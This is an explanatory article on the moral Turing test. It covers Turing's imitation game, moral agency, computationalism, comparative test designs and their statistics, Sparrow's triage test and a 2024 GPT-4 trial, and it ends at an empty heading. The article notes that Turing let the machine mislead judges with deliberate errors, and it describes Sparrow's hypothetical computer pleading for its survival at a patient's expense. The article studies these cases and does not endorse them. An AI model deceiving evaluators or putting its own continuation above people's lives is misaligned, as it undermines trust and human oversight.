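# The Moral Turing Test and the Dispute over the Brain as a Computer

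## Background: Turing's test, moral agents and the computational view of the mind

A moral Turing test is a proposed way of judging whether a machine has moral ability. People compare the machine's answers to moral questions, or its actions, with those of a human, and the machine does well if they cannot tell which is which. The proposal adapts a test of thinking that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what such a test could establish, and their disagreement often involves another, about whether the human brain is a kind of computer.

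Suppose a care robot in a nursing home runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A resident tells the robot that she has stopped taking her sleeping tablets and asks it not to tell anyone. That evening, her daughter asks the robot whether her mother is taking everything the doctor prescribed. The robot replies that she should ask her mother.

Plenty of good nurses would have given the same answer, but the answer alone doesn't show how the machine arrived at it. Perhaps the manufacturer set the robot to deflect every question from a relative, in which case it was right only by luck and would have deflected even if the resident had stopped taking insulin. Perhaps the model produced the sentence because similar sentences tend to follow similar questions in the text it learned from, which looks like mimicry. Or perhaps something in the machine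 weighed the resident's wish for privacy against the small danger of a missed sleeping tablet, and would have reached the opposite decision for insulin. One could try to find out by changing the details of the case and checking whether the answers change as they should. Turing's idea relies entirely on this kind of questioning, but one could also look inside the machine for whatever produced the answers.

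### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a guessing game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking questions. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, which Turing thought she could probably do best by telling the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

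To pass, the machine only has to fool interrogators about as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman. Some readers have concluded that Turing wanted the machine to pass for a woman too. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely, because later in the paper Turing has a man play the other part, and in a radio discussion he spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. In the version now called the Turing test, the judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden human and tries to say which is the machine.

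The judge may ask anything. The human player has to help the judge, and the machine may do whatever it can to mislead. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, as a person's might be. Turing confirmed in a 1952 BBC radio broadcast that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who studies Turing's work, describes the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

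The judge may not demand a practical demonstration, so players can boast of their strength or heroism without having to prove it. Turing wanted this restriction. Typed conversation separates intellectual capacities from physical ones, and he saw no reason to mark a machine down for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The game therefore tests only what a player says about a hard choice, because the judge never sees the player make one.

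Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing’s Test and the Philosophical Implications*, relates that Turing described an earlier version of his test, limited to chess, in a 1948 report. A poor player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. The 1950 game covered almost anything people do, whereas a moral Turing test is limited to right and wrong.

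Turing pointed out that examiners already use a two-person form of the game when they question a student aloud to discover whether he really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined such an examination for a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, which is also a winter's day, the machine has to deal with that as well. The follow-up questions are the most important part of the test, because a stock reply that fits the first question is unlikely to fit the third. Asking the care robot about insulin after asking it about sleeping tablets tests it in the same way.

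As for what passing would show, Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking and declined, in the 1952 broadcast, to give a definition. Copeland's introduction to Turing spells out the difference. A machine might think in some very unhuman way, stand out at once in conversation and lose, a possibility that Turing himself raised. So losing does not show that a machine cannot think. Winning, on the other hand, is arguably enough to show that it can. Copeland compares breathing: anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person may be alive without doing so. A test of this kind, which proves the property if the candidate passes and proves nothing if the candidate fails, is a sufficiency test. (Why Turing thought winning was enough is something scholars still argue about.)

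Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. He presented this figure only as a prediction, though people sometimes take it for the pass mark. In 1952 he gave a longer estimate, at least 100 years, for a game with no questions barred. In the 2024 entry *The Turing Test* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Proudfoot wrote that designers of large language models were the latest researchers to claim a pass, but called such claims moot on the ground that no reported test had yet kept to the conditions Turing specified.

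Turing's 1950 paper lists things that people say no machine will ever do, including "tell right from wrong", fall in love, and enjoy strawberries and cream. His general answer was that people had seen only ugly, single-purpose machines and assumed that all machines must share their limits. He then replied separately to several items on the list, but not to telling right from wrong.

### Four questions about a moral machine

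Someone who asks whether the care robot is moral could be asking at least four things, and the answers need not agree.

- Does it give acceptable answers? This is a question about moral performance, the production of morally acceptable outputs by whatever means. A medicine cabinet that opens only for a nurse's badge performs acceptably in its small way, and nobody credits the cabinet with a conscience.
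- Does it act for moral reasons? This is a question about moral competence, which means producing acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The robot would have to keep the secret because the resident confided in it and silence does little harm, and those facts would have to make a difference to what it does.
- Is it responsible? If the robot gave the secret away, would it make sense to blame the robot, or only the people who built it and put it on the ward?
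- Can anyone wrong it? If a visitor kicks the robot, the visitor may wrong the nursing home that owns it. The question is whether the visitor also wrongs the robot.

Philosophers call a being that can act rightly or wrongly a moral agent, and a being that others can wrong a moral patient. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a patient, since its parents can wrong it by neglect but it cannot yet wrong anyone.

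Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, finds three features in the usual definitions of a moral agent. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. Other people demand that it keep to moral standards, whether or not they predict that it will. It is also morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. Only rational adults qualify under this conception, which excludes young children and animals.

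Brey illustrates the first feature with someone who finds a wallet. The finder weighs moral and other considerations, judges that the police should have the wallet, forms the intention to hand it in, and does so. This is the act of a moral agent because moral considerations guide the intention and the resulting action. Philosophers usually hold that responsibility also presupposes free will. Responsibility makes praise, blame, reward and punishment appropriate responses to what someone has done.

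The standard conception thus combines acting for moral reasons and being responsible in one term, although one can occur without the other. A six-year-old may keep a friend's secret because she promised to, which is a good moral reason, but adults would still not hold her responsible in the way they would a nurse. The three features also don't settle whether anyone can wrong the agent.

Writers on technology often use "moral agent" more loosely. Brey reports that the sociologist Bruno Latour equates speed bumps with police officers who wave cars down, since both enforce a moral rule about driving slowly where people live. According to Brey, Powers and Johnson count a speed bump as a moral agent because its designer intended it to slow cars, but they don't count a pothole as an agent at all because nobody intended it. Other authors reserve the term for robots and software that act autonomously,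 and Brey would rather not extend it to artifacts. In the broadest usage, an artificial moral agent is a machine whose choices are governed by moral considerations. Authors' requirements for such a machine range from giving acceptable answers to deserving punishment for bad ones.

### Computation and computationalism

To compute is, roughly, to pass from one state to another according to fixed rules. When Turing wrote, a "computer" could still be a person, and he explained electronic computers by comparing them to a clerk who calculates on paper, following a book of rules with no authority to depart from it in any detail. Rules of this sort make up an algorithm. Michael Rescorla, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, describes an algorithm as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem, with instructions that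 take no special ingenuity to follow. Long division is an example.

Turing gave a simple example of a machine that works by such rules. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights up in one of the wheel's three positions. The wheel's current position and the lever's setting determine the wheel's next position. A table with six entries, one for each combination of position and setting, describes all the wheel's movements.

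The Turing machine, which he had introduced in 1936 and which remains the standard model of computation, adds a memory to a table of this kind. It is an abstract device with an endless tape divided into cells, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner reads one cell at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the scanner writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell to the left or right, and it may change its state. The table determines these actions from the scanner's current state and the symbol in front of it.

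A very small Turing machine can add one to a number written on the tape as a row of strokes. The scanner starts at the left end of the row. If the cell holds a stroke, the scanner moves right. If the cell is blank, the scanner writes a stroke and the machine stops. Three strokes become four, although the machine's table of rules covers only strokes and blanks, not numbers.

Turing argued that for any procedure a person could carry out on symbols by rote, some machine of this type can carry it out too, and almost all later writers have agreed. He also proved that one machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape starts with a coded copy of that machine's table. A personal computer is almost universal in this sense, but its memory is finite.

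Computationalism, also called the computational theory of mind, is the view that thinking is computation in the brain, or that such computation explains thinking. Matteo Colombo, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026), treats it as a cluster of positions and calls it the main paradigm in cognitive science today. Its supporters disagree about the kind of computation involved. Some think it consists of operations on symbols that combine like the words of a language. Others think it happens in networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, whose connections change as the network learns.

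Hardly anyone claims that the brain is literally a Turing machine. Rescorla lists the differences that computationalists allow, including finite memory, input from the senses and output to the muscles, randomness, and many operations at once, where Turing's scanner performs one at a time. He also prefers "computing system" to "computer", because "computer" suggests a programmable device, and most Turing machines, such as the one that only adds a stroke, are not programmable.

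Computationalists hold that a true description of thinking can leave out the physical material. On this view, the same computation could run in silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers. Turing had made a similar point about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer that was to work entirely by wheels and cards. The engine would have computed without electricity, so the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is only a superficial likeness.

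Whether the brain is a computer bears on whether a machine could be a moral agent. Suppose that when a nurse decides to keep a patient's secret, her brain computes the decision by some procedure, even if it is complicated and she could explain little of it. If that procedure can also run on a computer, then a machine could reach the decision the way she does, and it might have as good a claim as hers to be acting for moral reasons.

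## The moral Turing test and what it would require

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the moral Turing test in their 2000 paper *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. Allen is a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition. In a 2010 interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence, he recalled starting from the technical question of whether anyone could compute what an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's requires. He was not an ethicist himself, so he took the question to Varner, an ethicist.

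Anyone who builds a machine to act morally needs some way to tell whether it does. One could check its choices against the correct ethical theory, but people disagree about which theory is correct. Jeremy Bentham judged actions by the pleasure and pain they produce, while Immanuel Kant judged them by whether the agent acts on a principle that everyone could adopt, and he thought lying always wrong. Suppose the daughter in the nursing home asks the care robot whether her mother has stopped taking her sleeping tablets. Falsely answering "no" would keep the secret and prevent a quarrel, so an examiner who follows Bentham might fully approve of the answer, but one who follows Kant would fail the robot for lying.

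Engineers have a version of the same problem. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) observes that they are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that nobody has a clear specification for moral behaviour. The paper proposes postponing the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and trying to make machines act as if they were moral agents.

A moral Turing test (MTT) uses a guessing game in place of an ethical theory, much as Turing used one in place of a definition of thinking. The judge only has to say which of the two players is the machine, so she does not need an opinion about lying.

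### From conversation to comparison

The simplest version of the moral Turing test is the imitation game limited to questions about morality. If judges do no better than guessing at identifying the machine, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion. A judge might ask both players what they would tell the daughter, and then what they would tell a doctor.

Skill in moral conversation is an odd thing to require, though. A night nurse may handle moral questions well for thirty years and still explain herself badly, and a machine with the same strengths and weaknesses might be identified within minutes. The conversational version is also less neutral between ethical theories than it looks. Allen, Varner and Zinser thought that its emphasis on articulate judgement would suit a Kantian, for whom the reasoning behind an act is part of what makes it good. A utilitarian, who follows Bentham in judging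 acts by their results, has little reason to care how well anybody argues.

They then described a version in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine actually did in morally significant situations, with identifying details removed, and tries to say which agent is the machine. One description might read: "A relative asked about the resident's medication. The agent told her to ask the resident." Whoever prepares the descriptions also has to leave out behavior that would reveal the machine, such as answering the same anxious question forty times in one night without a cross word.

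But answering patiently for the fortieth time is good conduct, and here it would make the machine fail, because judges can easily recognise a machine that behaves consistently better than people do. Allen, Varner and Zinser concluded that distinguishability was the wrong criterion. In their comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), judges still read paired descriptions without names, but they say whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if they don't pick it as the less moral agent.

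This solves the problem of the machine that is too good, but it makes the result depend on the judges' moral opinions. Judges could play the guessing game without any, but they need some to pick the less moral of two agents. A judge who agrees with Bentham and one who agrees with Kant will disagree about the robot's flat "no" to the daughter, as the two examiners did. The designers of a cMTT don't have to choose an ethical theory, but by choosing the judges they choose a mixture of theories, probably without knowing the proportions.

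Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, think that even with paired descriptions, the test depends too much on talk. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who rejected the MTT in 2016, had made a similar complaint, but Thomas and Hussain also distinguish attributing a moral predicate to an action, as when someone calls Mr X's lie wrong, from performing a morally relevant action, as when someone tells Mr Y the truth when a lie would have been convenient. They give the example of an author at a laptop who writes, correctly, that helping people in need is good, but never helps anybody. A machine that sorts other people's lies into permissible and impermissible ones has likewise shown only that it can attribute moral predicates.

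This is a good objection to the conversational version. It works less well against the paired descriptions, because Allen, Varner and Zinser asked for descriptions of actual actions. The judge only reads, but the machine must have acted. The reporting is still a problem, because somebody has to write each description and decide which details matter. For example, "told her to ask the resident" leaves out whether the agent said it kindly, or said it after reading out the resident's other prescriptions.

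### Is the human standard too low?

Allen, Varner and Zinser had reservations about the cMTT themselves, mainly because a machine might pass it too easily. The result depends on the total over many pairs, so a machine could do several things that judges find worse than what the human did and still pass by doing well elsewhere. Allen and his colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must not be judged worse in any single pair. But even a machine that met this rule would only have matched a human, and humans often behave badly. People building a moral machine might want an exemplary agent and not just a typical one.

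Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, agree that matching humans is too low a standard. They argue that people will depend on robots for their safety, so a robot as fallible as a human isn't good enough. They describe the cMTT as a way to establish which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. This is a much harder test than the one Allen, Varner and Zinser described, since a machine that ties with the human in every pair would pass only theirs. The machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson also want machines to be more ethical than people. *Towards Moral Machines*, a published discussion of their work, describes the aim as creating ethical agents that don't copy the "imperfect" patterns of human behaviour.

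Allen returned to the moral Turing test in a 2009 book with Wendell Wallach. According to Philosophy Now's review of the book, *Moral Machines*, they held that for practical design "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter" and suggested that machines might one day exceed human morality. But in *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) still called machines that could follow moral principles, let alone understand them, a remote prospect.

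A higher standard also creates a problem that a human-level standard does not, because judges may not recognize a machine that is morally better than they are. If a cMTT had been held in a slave-owning town in 1800 with a machine that helped people escape, most of the judges would probably have picked the machine as the less moral agent. A machine can do well on the cMTT by behaving better than people usually do by standards they already accept, such as patience and honesty. The test is much less suited to a machine that departs from those standards, even if the machine is right.

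### What a tester has to settle first

The 2000 proposal is a sketch of about a page. It leaves open several decisions that anyone running the test has to make, and those decisions can affect whether the result is a pass or a failure.

The result of a moral Turing test can depend on who judges it. A scene from the film *I, Robot*, discussed by Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, illustrates this. After a car accident, Detective Spooner is in a river, trying to save a twelve-year-old girl from drowning. A robot calculates that he is more likely to survive than she is, and saves him. Its choice is defensible by its consequences, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think it is also defensible under the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing a harm as a side effect when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Spooner is sure that a human would have gone for the girl, and he has disliked robots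 ever since. If judges like him compared an anonymous account of this rescue with one in which a human saved the girl, they would pick the robot as less moral, but a panel of emergency planners might well pick the human.

A moral Turing test needs to specify which human the machine is compared with. It could be a moral philosopher, an average adult, or the nurse on duty, who may be at the end of a double shift. A manufacturer that can choose the human can make the test easy to pass. The human should also have the same information and the same time to decide as the machine. Otherwise judges may blame the nurse for something she couldn't have known.

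A moral Turing test could judge a machine by what it says or by what it does. Conversation is easier to test, because no responsible nursing home will put an untested robot in charge of insulin so that researchers can collect descriptions of its actions. Simulation offers a compromise. The 2020 proposal *Passing the Moral Turing Test* uses a "gridworld", a simple simulated environment, in which an artificial agent learns to trade off monetary profit against fair dealing. Unlike statements in a conversation, the agent's choices have simulated consequences. Only further tests could show whether an agent that deals fairly in a gridworld would also do so on a hospital ward.

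Testers who use deeds must also decide whether to hide the agent's identity. Scheutz and Malle designed an experiment that reveals it. They wrote a dilemma set in a coal mine, with the same structure as the trolley problem, in which a robot can replace the human while everything else stays the same. Participants say whether what the agent did was morally wrong. This design can show whether people hold robots to different standards, which a cMTT with the names removed can't do. Those standards matter for a care robot, because the residents will know that it is a robot.

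A machine's score on a moral Turing test depends on which cases the tester chooses. Suppose a robot deflects every question from a relative, which is right when the question is about sleeping tablets and wrong when it is about insulin. If 95 of 100 test cases involve sleeping tablets and the rest involve insulin, the robot acts rightly in 95 per cent of them. If half involve insulin, the same robot acts rightly in 50 per cent. A score means little unless the cases resemble the ones the machine will meet, and a tester should probably include more of the dangerous cases even if they are rare in practice. Textbook dilemmas are a poor choice for the further reason that a machine may have a stock answer to them.

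A machine can pass the test despite a few terrible acts, because the result depends only on how often judges pick it as less moral. Suppose that over 100 pairs the machine behaves slightly better than the human in 97, and in the other three it lets someone die to avoid an awkward conversation. Judges pick it as less moral only three times, so it passes easily. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a stricter rule, under which a machine fails if it is judged worse in any pair. That rule would fail this machine, but it would also fail almost everyone else. If two equally good nurses were compared with each other, each would come off worse in about half of the pairs, so both would fail.

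A tester could avoid both results by listing grave wrongs in advance and failing any machine that commits one. People who disagree about ethical theory may still agree on such a list, at least for a nursing home. The remaining problem is that detecting rare wrongs requires a very large test. A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A machine that commits no grave wrong in 200 cases might therefore still commit one in up to 1.5 per cent of cases, or about five a week for a robot that handles fifty such cases a day. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a tester would need around 30,000 cases without a grave wrong.

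In a 2026 survey, Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik looked at collections of scenarios, simulated environments and sets of moral questions for language models. They found no agreed standards for evaluating and comparing what such tests are supposed to measure.

### What a score near chance shows

A tester also has to decide what counts as being unable to tell the machine from a human. Suppose judges in a conversational MTT make 200 independent judgements and identify the machine correctly in 112 (56 per cent). If they were all guessing, they would get 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. Their score is 12 above that average, so *z*, the distance from the average in standard deviations, is 12/7.1, or about 1.7. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 100, in either direction, about 9 per cent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.09).

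By the usual convention, researchers reject chance only if *p* is below 0.05. Here they can't, so the machine passes, but it would have failed if the judges had given two more correct answers.

But the trial's failure to detect a difference doesn't show that the judges were guessing, because the trial was too small to rule a difference out. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/200), so the true detection rates compatible with the data run roughly from 49 to 63 per cent. At 49 per cent, judges can't tell the machine from the human, but at 63 per cent they can do so often enough, though not reliably, that nobody would call the two indistinguishable.

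Smaller trials are even easier to pass, so a manufacturer could improve its machine's chances by hiring fewer judges. If there are only 20 judgements, the judges can be right in 14 of them (70 per cent) without the result differing significantly from chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

An equivalence test removes this incentive because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that judges can't tell. The tester chooses a range of detection rates too close to chance to matter, say 45 to 55 per cent, and the machine passes only if the data rule out rates outside it. If the observed rate is exactly 50 per cent and each limit is tested at the 5 per cent level, 1.645 standard errors must fit within 5 percentage points. The standard error is 0.5/√*n*, so *n* must be at least (1.645 × 0.5/0.05)², which rounds up to 271 judgements.

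That number is enough only if the judges score exactly 50 per cent, which seldom happens even when they are guessing. To have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence when judges are guessing, a tester needs about 860 judgements. An observed rate of 56 per cent would fail in a trial of any size because it lies outside the margin.

The lower limit of 45 per cent matters when judges can tell the two sets of answers apart but attach the wrong names to them. If judges expect machines to sound cold, and this machine sounds warmer than the human, they might identify it correctly in only 35 per cent of cases. Under the original rule this machine passes, because the judges don't identify it *above* chance. Whether it should pass depends on what the tester wants to know: whether the machine can be mistaken for a human, or whether its moral talk is like a human's.

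All these figures assume independent judgements. If twenty judges make ten judgements each, a judge who has noticed one telltale sign of the machine may be right ten times for the same reason. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgements per judge and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same judge. With *m* = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 200 judgements carry about as much information as 105 independent ones.

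In a cMTT only one side of the margin matters, because a machine shouldn't fail when judges pick the human as less moral. The manufacturer would have to show that judges pick the machine as less moral in fewer than, say, 55 per cent of pairs. This again takes at least 271 judgements if they pick each agent exactly half the time, and fewer if they pick the machine less often. Somebody still has to choose the margin, and whether five percentage points of moral inferiority is tolerable can't be settled by statistics.

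### An "as if" test and a test for ten-year-olds

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm call their version of the MTT an "as if" test. A robot passes if its behavior at least meets the ethical standards people normally find acceptable, whatever goes on inside it. They point out that people call a woman generous because of how she behaves, and they see no reason to demand more of a robot. They acknowledge that most moral philosophers do demand more. Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well, and Kant thought that the reasons for an act count. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm reply that, in practice, people have access only to performance when judging either humans or robots. Bohn defends the test at greater length in *The Moral Turing Test*.

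Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think passing the test would be only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. They distinguish moral reasoning, which derives a verdict from principles and facts, from moral decision-making, in which an agent could put its own interests first but sometimes doesn't. A robot can pass without being free to act selfishly, but it needs some way to represent free choice. For this they turn to the logician Arthur Prior, who pictured time as a line that branches into several possible futures.

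In Prior's notation, F(1)*p* means that *p* will be true tomorrow, M means "it is possible that" and O means "it is obligatory that". Let *p* be "the daughter knows about the tablets". This evening, MF(1)*p* and MF(1)¬*p* are both true, since the robot can tell her or keep quiet. A designer then adds principles that connect obligation with possibility. One candidate is

OF(*x*)*p* → MF(*x*)*p*

which means that if an outcome is obligatory, it is possible. With this principle, the robot can't have a duty to keep the secret if the daughter is bound to find out anyway. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm leave open which principles of this type a system should accept.

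Prior believed that one could infer a person's duty automatically from a complete description of the situation and of the relevant moral rules. Since nobody has such a description, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect a system of this kind to work only within a limited domain and always to fail the MTT in some cases outside it. They also claim that human ethics goes beyond any formal system in principle. Their main evidence is the rescue of Detective Spooner, which seems too weak to support so general a claim, since many humans would side with the robot. They also concede that people have to revise their moral rules when a new case shows that the rules are inadequate, so the need for revision doesn't by itself set machines apart. They better support their more modest conclusion that a system that passes an MTT may still make unsatisfactory decisions in practice, because practice includes situations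 that the test left out.

Kim and Byun (2021), in *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test*, also adopt the "as if" approach, but compare the machine with children. They start from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people first obey to avoid punishment or gain a reward, then respect social expectations and laws, and finally, in some cases, act on principles they accept for themselves. They adapt this to machines in three stages: carrying out orders, responding to rewards and punishments, and following social norms.

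Their test uses a story about Aimer, a fictional healthcare robot. Minho, a boy with cavities, asks Aimer for candy, and Aimer brings it. Minho presses a "like" button, but his mother, father and grandmother press "dislike". The next day, Aimer refuses when Minho asks for candy again, and also refuses when he tells it to fetch some secretly from Mina's house next door. Respondents say what they would do in Aimer's place and why. Those who wouldn't take Mina's candy because stealing is wrong count as reasoning from social norms, while those who cite the family's wishes count as reasoning from rewards and punishments.

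The researchers presented the story to 422 pupils at three elementary schools in Seoul, 210 in the fourth grade and 212 in the sixth. They concluded that children of about ten are between the first and second stages. They did not test a robot, but they also concluded that a future healthcare robot with a similar pattern of answers would pass.

Their figures give this conclusion little support. On a scale from 0 to 4, the fourth-graders' average scores for a "yes" answer were 2.05 for orders, 2.04 for rewards and punishments, and 2.00 for social norms. With 210 children and a standard deviation of about 1.7, differences this small can't be distinguished from chance. For a "no" answer, social norms scored clearly highest, at 2.96, compared with 2.07 for orders and 1.78 for rewards and punishments. One could as easily use these scores to place the children at the third stage, at least when they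 refuse.

The design also lacks much of what makes Turing's game demanding. Nobody questions the machine, so nobody can follow up a suspiciously neat answer. The machine chooses from a few prepared reasons and passes if its choices resemble the children's, including any mistakes they make. The children are about ten, and few families would want a healthcare robot with the judgement of a ten-year-old. However, Kim and Byun present the comparison as a way to classify a machine's morality, and a child may serve that purpose as well as an adult.

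### The Turing Triage Test

In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Turing's idea to ask when a machine would have moral standing. He later defined moral standing as the power of some creatures to place others under an obligation to respect their interests. His test is therefore for moral patients rather than moral agents, and a newborn baby would pass it despite failing every version of the MTT.

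The test consists of two decisions. A fire has cut off most of a hospital's electricity, and the senior medical officer can keep only one of two patients on life support. Her choice may haunt her for years. Later the battery of the hospital's diagnostic computer begins to fail, and the computer starts to draw power that the surviving patient needs. The computer is an artificial intelligence that can learn, reason and converse so well that people on the telephone take it for a human, and it pleads for its existence. The officer must either let the patient die or switch off the computer, which would fuse its circuits and prevent it from ever running again.

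Sparrow argues that machines will have the moral standing of persons when the second decision is the same kind of dilemma as the first. There must be good grounds for deciding either way, so it must sometimes be reasonable to save the machine and let the patient die. Unlike the judge in an MTT, the medical officer knows which is the machine.

Sparrow then considers a popular account on which being a person depends on capacities such as reasoning, self-consciousness and having long-term projects. If that account is right, future machines could pass the test. Engineers could also go on improving these capacities until a machine had more of them than any human, and the medical officer would then always have to save the machine. He expects readers to find this absurd, and he takes that as a reason to reject the account.

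Sparrow proposes instead that a person is a being towards whom remorse, grief and sympathy make sense. The medical officer's first decision is a dilemma because she could intelligibly feel remorse towards the particular patient she let die, and see that patient's face in her dreams. Sparrow thinks no one could seriously feel this about a machine. He imagines one that looks like a filing cabinet with rows of lights. An engineer explains which pattern of lights means pain and which means happiness, and people treat the machine accordingly. Then she comes back and apologises for having read from the wrong manual. Now they wonder whether she is right this time, and whether the machine feels anything at all. Sparrow argues that no further study of the machine's behaviour or structure could settle the doubt. Nor would an expressive face and body remove it, because people would still know that somebody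 had designed them.

Sparrow's conclusion depends on how people could intelligibly respond to machines, which is harder to establish than he allows. He admits that some people already say they grieve for machines, but replies that they are being sentimental or misusing words. He insists that this is a point about concepts, not a prediction. But if enough people came to mourn machines in earnest, and thought it callous of others not to, it would be hard to keep saying that they had all misunderstood the word "grief".

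Researchers have also tried a test of this kind on a real robot, though with much simpler behaviour. In *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test*, people watched AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and tried to tell when a human was controlling it. The researchers wanted to know what would lead people to treat an artificial agent as having moral value. They began with the social behaviour of animals, which does not involve answering questions about ethics.

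## What happened when language models were tested

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of the tests that Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000. They tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since replaced several times, so their results show how people judged an early system.

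### GPT-4 against the best of 68 undergraduates

The researchers began with ten short descriptions of people breaking rules. Five described moral violations, such as a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, and five described breaches of convention, such as someone wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course wrote a few sentences on why each act was or wasn't wrong. Two raters chose the best answer for each act, partly by whether it gave a moral reason and partly by how far they agreed with it. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers used its first answer to each. This selection favoured the humans, though all of them were undergraduates.

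GPT-4 originally wrote much more than the students, so the researchers limited it to 600 characters. Its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the chosen students. The researchers also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost every GPT-4 answer.

American adults then read the ten pairs online, with the texts side by side and without the writers' names. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and they could say they had no preference. After they had answered, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one text in each pair. The judges then went through the pairs again and picked the text they thought was the chatbot's.

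The paper's abstract gives the number of judges as 299, but the results come from 286. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 299 finished, and 13 of those failed attention checks.

On each question, a judge's score could range from −10, for choosing GPT-4's answer in all ten pairs, to +10, for always choosing the student's. The median score for overall quality was −1.40, a slight preference for GPT-4. A judge who always stated a preference would average −1.4 by choosing GPT-4 about 5.7 times in ten. Aharoni and colleagues call the effect large (*r* = −0.64), but this *r* is the test statistic *z* divided by the square root of the number of judges, or −10.88/√286. It is large when most judges prefer the same side, even if each preference is slight.

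The judges' preference was strongest on intelligence (median −3) and weaker on virtue, fairness and trustworthiness (median −1). They had no reliable preference on compassion, emotion or bias.

The judges correctly identified the computer's text in about 71 per cent of judgements on average, with a range of 58 to 82 per cent depending on the pair of texts. Of the judges, 80.1 per cent were right more than half the time. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that the judges would do no better than chance.

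### Passing one test and failing the other

The same people judged the same texts in both tests. GPT-4 passed the comparative test because judges did not pick it as the less moral writer, but it failed the original test because they could identify it.

The two results are compatible because any recognisable difference counts against a machine in the original test, even one that favours it or has nothing to do with morality. Suppose a nurse explains why she kept quiet about the sleeping tablets by saying "She told me in private," and the care robot says that the resident has a right to confidentiality and that the medical risk is small. A judge could easily prefer the robot's answer and then correctly pick out the robot when told that one of the two is a machine.

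The judges did need to be told that a machine was involved, though. Between the two rounds, the researchers asked who had written the texts, without mentioning computers, and only seven of the 286 judges guessed that a machine had played a part. Someone who gets a message from a nursing home, with nothing to suggest that a machine wrote it, is in the same position as the judges in the first round.

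Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given itself away by being better. Their own figures don't fit this very well. Judges preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the moral transgressions than on the breaches of convention, so if quality was the clue, they should have recognised it more easily on the moral ones. In fact they did slightly worse there, with about 70 per cent correct against 73. Ten pairs are too few to settle the matter, but the judges' own explanations also point elsewhere. Seventy per cent of them mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length, while 48 per cent mentioned how rational the explanation was. (They gave these explanations after the reveal, so some may be guesses about their own guesses.)

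### Did GPT-4 win on style?

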